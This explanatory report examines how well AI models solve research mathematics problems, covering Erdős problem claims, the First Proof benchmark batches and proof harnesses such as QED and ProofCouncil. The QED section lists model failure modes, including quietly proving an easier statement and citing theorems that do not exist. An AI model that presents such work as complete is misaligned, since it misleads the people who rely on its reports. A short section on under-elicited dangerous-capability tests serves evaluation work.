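| OpenAI's internal model | Suggested retries, expert feedback, choice among attempts | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Aletheia, version A | None during the work | 2, 5, 9, 10 |
| Aletheia, version B | None during the work | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
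| Aletheia, better of the two versions | Choice between two answers | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

These verdicts are less secure than a journal referee's decision. Feng and colleagues consulted seven experts on the proof for question 8. Five accepted it, and two thought it lacked detail. In *RMA* (2026), mathematicians graded first-batch solutions without knowing which system had written them, and a solution counted as correct only if every assigned expert accepted it. A 5–2 vote would be inconclusive under that rule.

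The gap between two and five does not measure how much the help contributed to OpenAI's score, because the organisers tested public models and OpenAI used a newer internal one. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said that its model solved questions 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as training continued that week, including question 6 and, two days later, question 4. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training, some from repeated attempts and some from staff. Aletheia's scores of four and five suggest that an internal system could do about as well without hints, but this evidence is indirect, and Aletheia solved neither question 4 nor question 6.

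Unaided runs of one fixed version of the model would have shown what it could do without help. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, staff did not keep clear records, which would have let outsiders see which suggestions mattered. OpenAI later described a prompting method meant to replace the human interventions, but it had tested the method on only one of the proofs. For the second batch, First Proof's organisers ran every system themselves.

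### Solutions that already existed

After his success with problem 339, Sawhney joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to search for others like it. ChatGPT found published solutions to nine more Erdős problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke described the problems as "listed as open". However, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and most of the posts disappeared.

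GPT-5 had still done something useful, since neither Bloom nor his website's readers had found those papers. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and the announcement credited the model with inventing proofs. An expert in the problem might have known about the earlier solution, but for an obscure question there may be no such expert.

Barreto and Price made a similar mistake a few weeks later. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and suggested that it might be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto accepted the correction and asked the website's members to search the literature more carefully. Unlike in the October case, the model had produced a proof, so the error was about whether the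 result was new.

By 4 January 2026 the pair had a proof of problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean and corrected some minor errors. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found at the time of writing. The word "autonomously" needs some qualification, because the model proved a tightened version of the problem after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Mathematicians also soon noticed that its methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then showed that his methods could solve problem 728 too. The AI's proof was the first to address the problem explicitly, but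 it was less original than it had seemed.

One claim that held up came later in January, when Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281. Tao called this perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open problem and found the proof rather different from earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

### Reporting only the successes

Suppose 100 people each give a model a different open problem, and it has a 2% chance of solving each one. On average it will solve two, and the probability that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%. If it solves two and only those two users post their results, everyone else sees two solved problems and no failures, just as they would if only two people had tried.

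Tao (2026) warned in a post on 17 January that people who make no progress with an AI tool have little reason to say so, and that reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both successes and failures on open problems. Their records suggested a true success rate of only one or two percent on the Erdős problems. With more than 600 of these open, that was still enough to produce an impressive number of solutions, but they were overwhelmingly to problems near the easy end of the range. Models have improved a great deal since January, so the rate is out of date, but the bias remains wherever people do not say how many problems they tried. OpenAI's October release was more informative because it included the number of problems the model had tried, about 4,000.

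Tao has also cautioned against judging a problem's difficulty by its age. Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have received little serious attention. A question from 1976 can be accurately described as "open for decades" even if only three people have ever considered it, each for an afternoon.

In January, the problems also tended to be easier when the AI did more of the work. In Tao's account, the fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly used standard techniques, while moderately complicated and novel ones came from long exchanges between people and AI tools. Someone who put both kinds in one list might conclude that models were solving the harder problems alone.

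These effects can compound. Suppose a model would solve 2% of the problems on a list in one attempt at each. If a specialist chooses problems on which it has a 10% chance per attempt, runs it eight times on each and recognises any correct proof, the success rate rises to 57%. If the specialist then announces only the successes, the public sees a success rate of 100%, although the model's ability has not changed.

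### What supervised results are good for

Mathematicians who use these models can reasonably say that they care only whether a model helps them prove theorems, not what it does alone. In ordinary use they choose the problem, correct mistakes and throw away bad attempts, so a test that forbids all this may be less relevant to them than a supervised result.

Armstrong, Kempe and Munos argue in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that it is short-sighted to conclude from one failed prompt that AI cannot do research mathematics. They tried the first batch of questions and thought, subject to further checks, that they had solved questions 3 and 10 with AI. They had to keep prompting the model, usually to explore several strategies when it was stuck or to check its work ruthlessly when it claimed to have finished. They are right, but much of what they describe is elicitation. An instruction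 to look for gaps contains no mathematics, and they themselves recommend automating part of the process. The stronger case for supervised results rests on help that is harder to automate, such as deciding whether a strategy makes sense.

There is good evidence that models can be useful when experts supervise them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with two other mathematicians and two Google researchers on a problem related to his own research, and said that Google's model had led them to new ideas. Kolda planned to use parts of the AI solution to question 10 in her own work.

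A model's usefulness to a person can be measured as uplift, which is how much more often the person solves problems with the model than without it. If a specialist solves 50% of a set of problems alone and 60% with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, and reporting only the 60% would make the model look far more important than it was. The specialist's time matters as well, because somebody has to read the model's output to find the correct proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the systems had together solved perhaps eight of the first batch's problems, but said they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

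The benefit also depends on who is using the model. Price says he does not understand enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets, and he relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who will. When a specialist succeeds by supervising the model, that is good evidence of what the specialist can do with it. But a user like Price could run the same prompts, get the same eight attempts and have no way to tell which one to believe.

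## How does a poor test hide what a model can do?

A badly designed test can make a model look weaker than it is, just as an expert's help can make it look stronger. A model that fails a problem gets the same score whether it lacks the ability to solve it or had too few attempts, too little time, no way to run a calculation, or a prompt that let it stop too early.

### Too few attempts

Balakin and colleagues ran the 100 Leipzig questions four times between May and September 2026, each time under different conditions.

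| Date | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 (GPT-5.5) | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 (GPT-5.5) | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 1 |

GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions when it had one attempt at each, and 75 nine days later when it had 20. The ten models in the first stage left 41 questions unsolved, but three of those models solved 25 of the 41 when they had 20 attempts at each. Models already tested could therefore solve most of the questions that had seemed beyond AI. Luck also produced some first-stage successes, since four questions solved in that stage went unsolved in all 60 attempts in the second.

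The second stage gives the fullest picture of how single attempts and repeated attempts differ.

| Model | Attempts that gave any answer | Correct attempts | Correct share of answers given | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 52% | 75% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 20% | 49% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 15% | 23% | 44 |

On average, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 solved about two thirds of the questions that it solved at least once in 20 attempts. For Claude, the share was only a third. Claude solved 19 questions in three or fewer of its 20 attempts and just one question every time, so a test with a single attempt misses most of the questions Claude can solve.

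Gemini and Claude also failed in different ways. Gemini gave no answer in 58% of its attempts, but about half of the answers it did give were right. Claude answered more often but was usually wrong. A longer time limit or a bigger budget might therefore help Gemini more, unless the questions it left blank were the ones it could not solve.

Even 20 attempts can be too few. If a model fails 20 times in a row, a success rate above about 14% per attempt is unlikely, because 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05, but a rate of 5% is still quite possible. GPT-5 failed another 100 times on each of ten FrontierMath problems, which is much better evidence of a real limit, because a success rate of 3% would have produced at least one solution about 95% of the time. Stronger models also need repeated testing. In May, with 20 attempts each, weaker models had solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September.

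### Tools, effort and time

In the first stage, Balakin and colleagues switched off web search and code execution because in earlier trials the models had used code for brute-force calculations that ran out of time, and had done worse than without it. By September, newer models could combine code with reasoning much better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one.

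Without the interpreter, GPT-5.6 Sol often used its whole budget on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. Even if it had answered all 16 correctly, it would have reached only 84, so at least six of the extra solutions were to questions it had previously got wrong. The interpreter may not explain the entire gain, because the second run also used a higher effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer. To measure the effect of code alone, a tester would have to keep everything else the same.

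Effort settings also affect comparisons between models. In May, GPT-5.5 ran at its maximum setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran below theirs because they timed out too often at maximum. Some of GPT-5.5's lead may come from this difference. More effort does not always help, though. In September, the Claude models used twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) at maximum effort and produced the same answers.

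Because of differences like these, the rise from 44 to 91 does not measure progress alone. The four stages used different models, numbers of attempts and tools, and they handled unanswered questions differently. When GPT-5.5 Pro returned no answer in June, Balakin and colleagues ran it again, but they did not do this for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, which left between 14 and 19 questions blank in each of its three runs.

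The rule for accepting questions probably lowered the first scores too. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five models answered it correctly, and the same runs supplied the models' first-stage scores. A question that a model could usually solve was more likely to get in if the model happened to get it wrong. GPT-5.5 averaged 44 correct answers per run in the first stage and 52 in the second, which fits this explanation, though a change of settings could also account for the rise. By September the questions had been public for three months, which may have raised the later scores. Running GPT-5.5 again in September with web search and code would have shown how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

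### The prompt and the word "open"

Barreto and Price had learned not to tell GPT-5.2 that a problem was unsolved. Price later got a proof from ChatGPT for Erdős problem 1196, about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m, includes Price's prompt. In it, he described the task as a test of how well the model could write original proofs, told it not to search the internet and asked for a complete proof or disproof, but didn't mention that the problem was open. The model worked for 80 minutes.

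Forbidding a search may have helped by keeping the model from learning that the problem was famous and unsolved, but it also kept the model from finding useful papers. One success is not enough to show which part of the prompt mattered. Price was in a similar position, since he knew nothing of the problem's history when he typed it in, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

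Most of the evidence that models hold back on open problems is anecdotal. A proper test would run one model many times on the same problems, with and without telling it that they are open, and compare the success rates. A model that gives up because a problem is open is in effect misjudging its own ability, and *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) argues that researchers have not adequately studied how well models judge their ability in research mathematics. Prompt writers at AI companies evidently think that persistence matters. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of an OpenAI prompt for another open problem was there to make the model put in the effort (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

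### Why single queries fail

Telling a model to try hard cannot make it notice its own mistakes. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) listed seven ways leading models failed when trying to prove research-level statements, and built a harness with a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Remedy in QED |
|---|---|
| A model that checks its own proof tends to accept it | Separate agents write and check the proof, and the checker sees only the problem and the finished proof |
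| It invents theorems or misstates real ones | The checker looks up every citation and compares the wording |
| It explains easy steps at length and skips hard ones | The prover must mark each hard original step and prove it in full detail |
| It abandons its plan when a step proves difficult | One agent plans, another writes, and a third decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again |
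| A checker with too many things to look for misses errors | One agent checks the overall structure first, and another then goes through the argument line by line |
| It quietly proves an easier statement | The checker compares the proved statement with the original word by word |
| Any one model has blind spots | Several models can write proofs in parallel |

An and colleagues then tested some of these remedies on two open problems in probability that QED had solved. They gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro five times as a single query, and all ten attempts left out essential steps. When they removed the rule about marking hard steps, QED's prover proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. When they removed the separate planning agent, the prover kept changing strategy and never wrote more than ten pages, while the successful proofs were 20 and 15 pages long. QED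 solved the second problem using the standard GPT-5.5, although the stronger Pro version had failed in all five attempts.

This is good evidence that a harness can bring out ability that a single query misses, but it does not show how often this happens. An and colleagues chose the two problems because QED had solved them, and QED succeeded on only five of the 18 research projects they tried. Failing five times in a row is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would do so about 17% of the time. The spending was also very unequal, since QED's proof of the first problem cost about $1,000, enough for dozens of single queries. A fairer comparison would spend the same amount on both methods and use the same automatic checker to choose among the single attempts.

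### ProofCouncil step by step

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, which Price helped develop, that deals with many of the same failures by making one model revise its work repeatedly. First, an author agent, GPT-5.5 Pro with the ability to run code and search the web, writes a proof. It keeps a notebook of ideas, partial results and failed approaches so that it can continue from them in later rounds.

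A critic, which is another GPT-5.5 Pro agent, then reads the proof and reports errors and gaps. The author revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. After the first round, the author can put questions to a council of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which answer without seeing one another's replies. They are instructed to suggest approaches and leave the line-by-line checking to the critic. The author can also give tasks to a compute agent, which has specialised algebra software and can download papers.

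The critic keeps a record of earlier drafts, so it can check whether the author has dealt with its objections. After several rounds, though, it may begin to overlook flaws in the argument, so the harness clears its memory every three rounds. A proof is finished only when the author marks it ready and it is accepted by both the critic and a fresh critic that has seen none of the earlier reviews. Otherwise the process continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

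The author's instructions also discourage giving up. They tell it to try to prove a missing lemma before listing it as a gap, and not to call a proof ready just because it has reached the last round. Schmitt and colleagues allowed ten rounds in early trials, but later raised the limit to 200 so that a run could use its full 24 hours. GPT-5.5 Pro's own review of the logs suggests that some solutions appeared only after several rounds of criticism, but a model's review is weak evidence.

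On one First Proof problem, the usual critic accepted the proof in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it every time. The human referees also found it incomplete. But the critics were not reliable in general, because they accepted a wrong proof of another problem and rejected a proof of a third that the referees thought needed only minor revisions. The author also tended to keep patching the same gap when it needed a new approach.

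ProofCouncil submitted proofs for nine of the ten First Proof problems and solved six. On the same nine, a single GPT-5.5 Pro query solved four at about a thirtieth of the cost. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the remaining problem because OpenAI's service repeatedly timed out. A score out of ten counts this as a failure, even though the timeouts are not evidence of the model's mathematical ability.

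### The first FrontierMath open problem

FrontierMath has four tiers of solved problems and a collection called Open Problems. Nobody knows the answers to the open problems, but a computer program can check a proposed solution. In March 2026, Barreto and Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them, the first in the collection that AI had solved.

The problem came from Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, and concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with a collection of groups of those points. For any selection of the groups, one can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. The question is how many points a hypergraph can have if every point is in some group and this count never exceeds n, whichever groups are picked. For n = 2, three points A, B and C are possible with the groups {A, B} and {A, C}. Either group alone gives two points, and both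 together give only B and C, because A is in both. Mathematicians already had a recipe for building such hypergraphs for any n, and the task was to find one that allows more points by some fixed percentage.

An archived version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimates that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried the problem and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. It also lists the problem as unsolved by GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Brian confirmed GPT-5.4 Pro's solution. He had wondered whether its approach might be possible, but it had seemed hard to work out.

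One reader commenting on Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the person asking the questions. On this view, Barreto and Price deserved most of the credit because they had found the right sequence of prompts. Another user, Geby Jaff, also got a solution soon after they did, which makes a lucky sequence less likely but does not rule out human cues.

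Epoch AI's own runs, some of which the same post had already reported, are better evidence against this view. Epoch AI tried other models on the problem four times each with its standard harness. According to its current page on the problem, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never did. The solution therefore did not depend on Barreto and Price's prompts. The models of early 2026 were probably the first that could solve the problem, and Barreto and Price were the first to notice.

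In these runs, Epoch AI did not check whether the other models could also write a full proof that their constructions always work. Four failures are also weak evidence that the older models cannot solve the problem, because a model with a 25% chance of success per attempt would fail all four times about 32% of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem from the collection because it judged the problem not notable enough, regardless of the merits of the AI's solution.

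### Which aids need a specialist

An aid needs only engineering if a program could apply it to every problem without anyone reading the problem. Repeated attempts, a code interpreter, a larger budget, a critic, a fresh critic and a standing instruction to close every gap all qualify. Barreto and Price had a ChatGPT Pro subscription that an AI researcher had given them. In Epoch AI's runs, other models solved the hypergraph problem with a fixed prompt.

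A hint about a particular problem, by contrast, makes a run supervised. QED lets an expert add such advice between rounds, such as a suggestion to use Fourier analysis, but An and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests.

Specialists are also still needed to notice when a model has misread a problem. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and received reviews of 21 results. In two cases ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier version of the problem. ProofCouncil's critic is unlikely to catch such errors because it reads the problem the same way as the proof's author. QED's word-by-word comparison catches some changes to a statement, but a model can keep every word and still misunderstand what the mathematician meant.

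Choosing among attempts can belong to either category. The Leipzig questions have an answer key and the hypergraph problem has a checking program, so software can pick out the correct attempts. Specialists had to write the key and the program, and the Leipzig contributors corrected a few answers during the evaluation, but software can then mark any number of attempts. For an ordinary proof, software has to judge the argument itself. In one set of runs, QED's checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the experts later agreed with all 17. That is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. ProofCouncil's critics accepted a wrong proof, so automatic checking cannot yet replace a specialist completely.

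The line between supervised and unsupervised runs is less clear when mathematicians build the harness. Schmitt and colleagues adjusted ProofCouncil's prompts between runs, partly in response to feedback from the researchers who had supplied problems. These general lessons do not make later runs supervised, because nobody gives the model an idea about the problem it is working on. However, the results on the researchers' problems come from a system that was still changing.

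### When a weak test is a safety problem

A mathematician who underestimates a model may miss a useful tool. The consequences can be worse when a test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of its attempts. An evaluator who makes five attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. If the company then releases the model, a user who makes 200 attempts and can tell which ones worked has a 98% chance of at least one success.

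A test meant to rule out an ability should give the model at least the tools, time and attempts that a determined user would have. It should also state the highest success rate consistent with the model's failures. For a user who can make many attempts and check them, the number of Leipzig questions that GPT-5.5 solved at least once (75) is a better guide to its ability than the share of its attempts that were correct (52%).

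Elicitation also has to keep up with the techniques users learn. In July 2026 Epoch AI's harness for its open problems gave models Python, a command line and web search, with a million output tokens for each of four runs. Epoch AI also hoped to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, according to its *About FrontierMath*. An evaluator whose harness lacks those techniques may judge a model harmless when a user who has read about them could misuse it. Specialists can misuse models too, and an autonomous test leaves out the hints and corrections they would supply.

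## How well do models solve unpublished research problems with no human help?

The best evidence comes from First Proof's second and third batches, in June and October 2026. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some AI solutions in the first batch nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had guided the work. For each later batch, they ran every system themselves and recruited about 30 specialists to grade the proofs.

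### How the second batch worked

Between March and May, mathematicians submitted problems that they had solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They also promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. Each problem came with a statement of what was new in the argument, how the proof went and how hard the problem was, often judged by how long it had taken. The organisers collected these statements in advance because a problem tends to look easier once a machine has solved it.

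Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to exclude problems that a model could solve by a standard method or by adapting a closely related published proof. In late April they tried their problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two candidates because the answer followed quickly from existing papers. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final benchmark.

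Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes this stage from a contributor's point of view. There were about 20 candidate problems, and their authors reworded them to get the most out of the models. One author found that the models could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably. Gilbert's own problem mixed probability with graph theory. The models had struggled with one step, but OpenAI was announcing so many results in combinatorics that Gilbert expected models to manage the step soon, and the problem went into a separate set for the public.

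The screening removed problems that ordinary models could already solve, so the final ten were probably harder for AI than a random sample of unpublished lemmas. The rewording had the opposite effect, because a mathematician's first draft of a question may be harder for a model to understand.

Any team could enter a program that called models available to the public on 28 May, provided that First Proof could publish its code, output and logs. The program had to take all ten problems and return its proofs within 24 hours without further interaction, but there was no spending limit. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, notes that the public-availability rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased. The June scores therefore show what a member of the public with enough money could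 get from AI, and the companies may have had stronger systems.

First Proof started each program on a fresh rented computer, gave it a file with the ten problems and collected its output when it finished or ran out of time. GPT-5.5 Pro had no harness, so the organisers sent it one query per problem. OpenAI supplied the prompt, which asked for a complete and rigorous proof and contained no mathematics. Nobody could give a system hints during its run.

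Two or three referees then graded each solution, identified to them by a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. Poor writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions". The editors combined the referees' reports into a single verdict, and the top two of the four grades, "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", counted as a pass.

### The June results

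The systems were GPT-5.5 Pro and three university harnesses. ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the verdicts beside the authors' own estimates of difficulty. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists the same verdicts.

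| Problem | Authors' estimate | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Fairly quick with the author's earlier paper, perhaps years without it | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
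| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not long, once one knows a trick | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
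| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed more than six. To benefit from all seven, a mathematician would have had to run more than one system and work out which proofs to trust.

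The UCLA harness produced passing proofs for the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro, its base model, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did so for four of those five, plus Problems 3 and 5. It produced nothing for the remaining one, Problem 6, because of an outage. Problems 3 and 5 cost it about $1,000 together, its other four passes cost $215, and the three problems where its proofs fell short cost about $1,900. Harnesses can extend what a model does, but in June most of the extra spending produced no additional passes.

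Momus's single pass probably understates what it could do. Its developers found that timeouts had corrupted at least four of its calls.

The pass on Problem 3, the question about weighted coins, also needs a qualification. The problem's authors had proved their inequality for every probability p up to 10^-46. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for 2/k appears to be new, but ProofCouncil missed the connection with the old conjecture about sets of numbers, which would have led it to the authors' result. Neither solution settles the whole question.

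### The authors' estimates and the outcomes

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed Problem 2, which comes from a question about the Möbius band, the loop you get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and gluing its ends together. In 2025 Schwartz published a proof that the strip's length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times its width, settling a conjecture from 1977. In the new problem, the paper is replaced with triangles that each shrink along the edge of the band and stretch along their other two sides. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit.

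Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the 2025 proof to solve the variant fairly quickly. He thought a person without that proof might need years, since he had spent about four years on the original problem, off and on. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. All three accepted solutions adapted his published argument, which finds two line segments on the band whose images in space are perpendicular and lie in one plane, then uses plane geometry to show that the band must be long enough. The systems therefore did roughly what Schwartz expected of a student who knew the proof. In the other half of the proof, which constructs bands close to the limit, ProofCouncil surprised the referees with a design made of six triangles.

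Search may explain why programs succeeded in June after models had failed in April. According to Gilbert, the April tests ran without web queries, whereas the June programs could fetch papers.

Problem 5, from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti, concerns a system that can be pictured as a string with fixed ends. Random noise shakes the string everywhere at every moment, and it gets an upward push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The push is too irregular for classical methods. The three mathematicians needed four to five weeks, and the right mix of people, to show with newer techniques that there is at most one equilibrium.

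ProofCouncil instead used the stochastic sewing lemma, a recent tool, to show that the push has only a small overall effect. Any outcome with probability zero for a string without the push therefore also has probability zero with it, and a classical argument then shows that there can be only one equilibrium. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the authors' own, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless. This is the best sign in the batch that a system can do more than adapt a closely related paper, though only one of the four systems managed it, in a single run that cost $313.

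Larry Guth of MIT supplied Problem 4. Suppose one four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. The problem is to determine what this implies about the side lengths of the two boxes. Guth found the answer as a postdoc in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. In the key step, he cuts a rectangle out of the second box, cuts everything that maps to it out of the first, and studies the topology of what remains.

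No system found that step. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951, more than its attempt at any other problem. It produced some of Guth's other ideas, then reduced the problem to an inequality it could not prove. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that does not exist, and Momus began from two false inequalities.

Models may have become able to solve Problem 4 a few months later. In September, Jiang and colleagues, a team that includes developers of the UCLA harness, ran a new harness called Ansatz on it with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a proof that Ansatz's own checker accepted. This is much weaker evidence than a pass under First Proof's rules, because no referee has graded the proof, Guth's solution had been public for three months (though Ansatz had no web access), and an operator had to force a consultation about the proof's structure.

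Among the ten problems, how long one took people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 took Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months, yet GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system passed Problem 10, which its contributor thought would take a strong graduate student two or three weeks. One reason may be that the human times include finding the right statement to prove. Greene and McCoy proved a special case in 2020 and realised only in 2023 that they could prove the stronger statement that the systems were given.

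Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others, but that they tended to be further from the existing literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation, but Problems 6 and 10 fit it less well. Two systems solved Problem 6, although Greene and McCoy say there is little literature on the conjecture behind it. No system passed Problem 10, which closely parallels a theorem about groups that its contributor had already published.

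Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team distinguished two kinds of failure. Sometimes the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, and sometimes they had the right plan but could not carry out the details. Problem 4 looks like the first kind. On Problem 10, a referee thought that ProofCouncil's approach was correct but that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the proof. ProofCouncil also went wrong in the details of Problem 8. Its authors had predicted a 60–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced system would find the right construction, and a 40–50% chance that it would give a clear and correct proof that the construction works. ProofCouncil stated the crucial part of that proof as a known fact, but no published paper contains it.

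### Was ProofCouncil's June score six or seven?

Schmitt and colleagues count six passes out of ten for ProofCouncil and leave Problem 6 out of their detailed analysis. According to First Proof's October press release, ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly, two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June.

The release does not explain the difference, but Problem 6 is the likely reason. Abouzaid and colleagues had thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have earned a flawless grade there without the outage, because it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 came from a separate retry.

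Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* is uncertain for a different reason, which is that some answers were on the edge of the "minor revisions" grade. It therefore gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro "four to five". The published verdicts are six and five, and a seven for ProofCouncil would assume a proof that nobody has seen. Six out of ten fairly describes what ProofCouncil delivered, but six out of nine is probably a better measure of its mathematics.

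### The third batch

In October the rules were similar, but the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long and the scoring changed. Jiang and colleagues report in *From Solvers to Research* that the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. An incorrect proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero.

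Suppose a correct proof always earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system with probability p of being right would gain p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by submitting, so it should submit only if p is more than one half. This scoring accounts for the effort of reading a wrong proof, which a simple count of solved problems leaves out. First Proof's headline totals are still simple counts, so a blank and a wrong proof both appear as failures.

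First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. The last column below is a calculation from the scores.

| System | Base models | Solved | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 60–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra, called directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 17–69% |
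| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0–28% |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left five problems blank and submitted five proofs, three of which passed. Its 60% success rate on the problems it answered matters to a mathematician who has to read the output, but it might have produced more correct proofs if it had attempted every problem. Siege also ran at high effort without web search, while GPT-6 Astra ran at maximum effort with web search.

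Between them, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra solved every problem. Jiang and colleagues report some scores by problem in their paper on Ansatz. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra did not, which the paper labels flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax. ProofCouncil did not solve a problem about geodesic boundaries, on which Astra scored 0.67. On each of two easier problems, four of the five systems received full marks.

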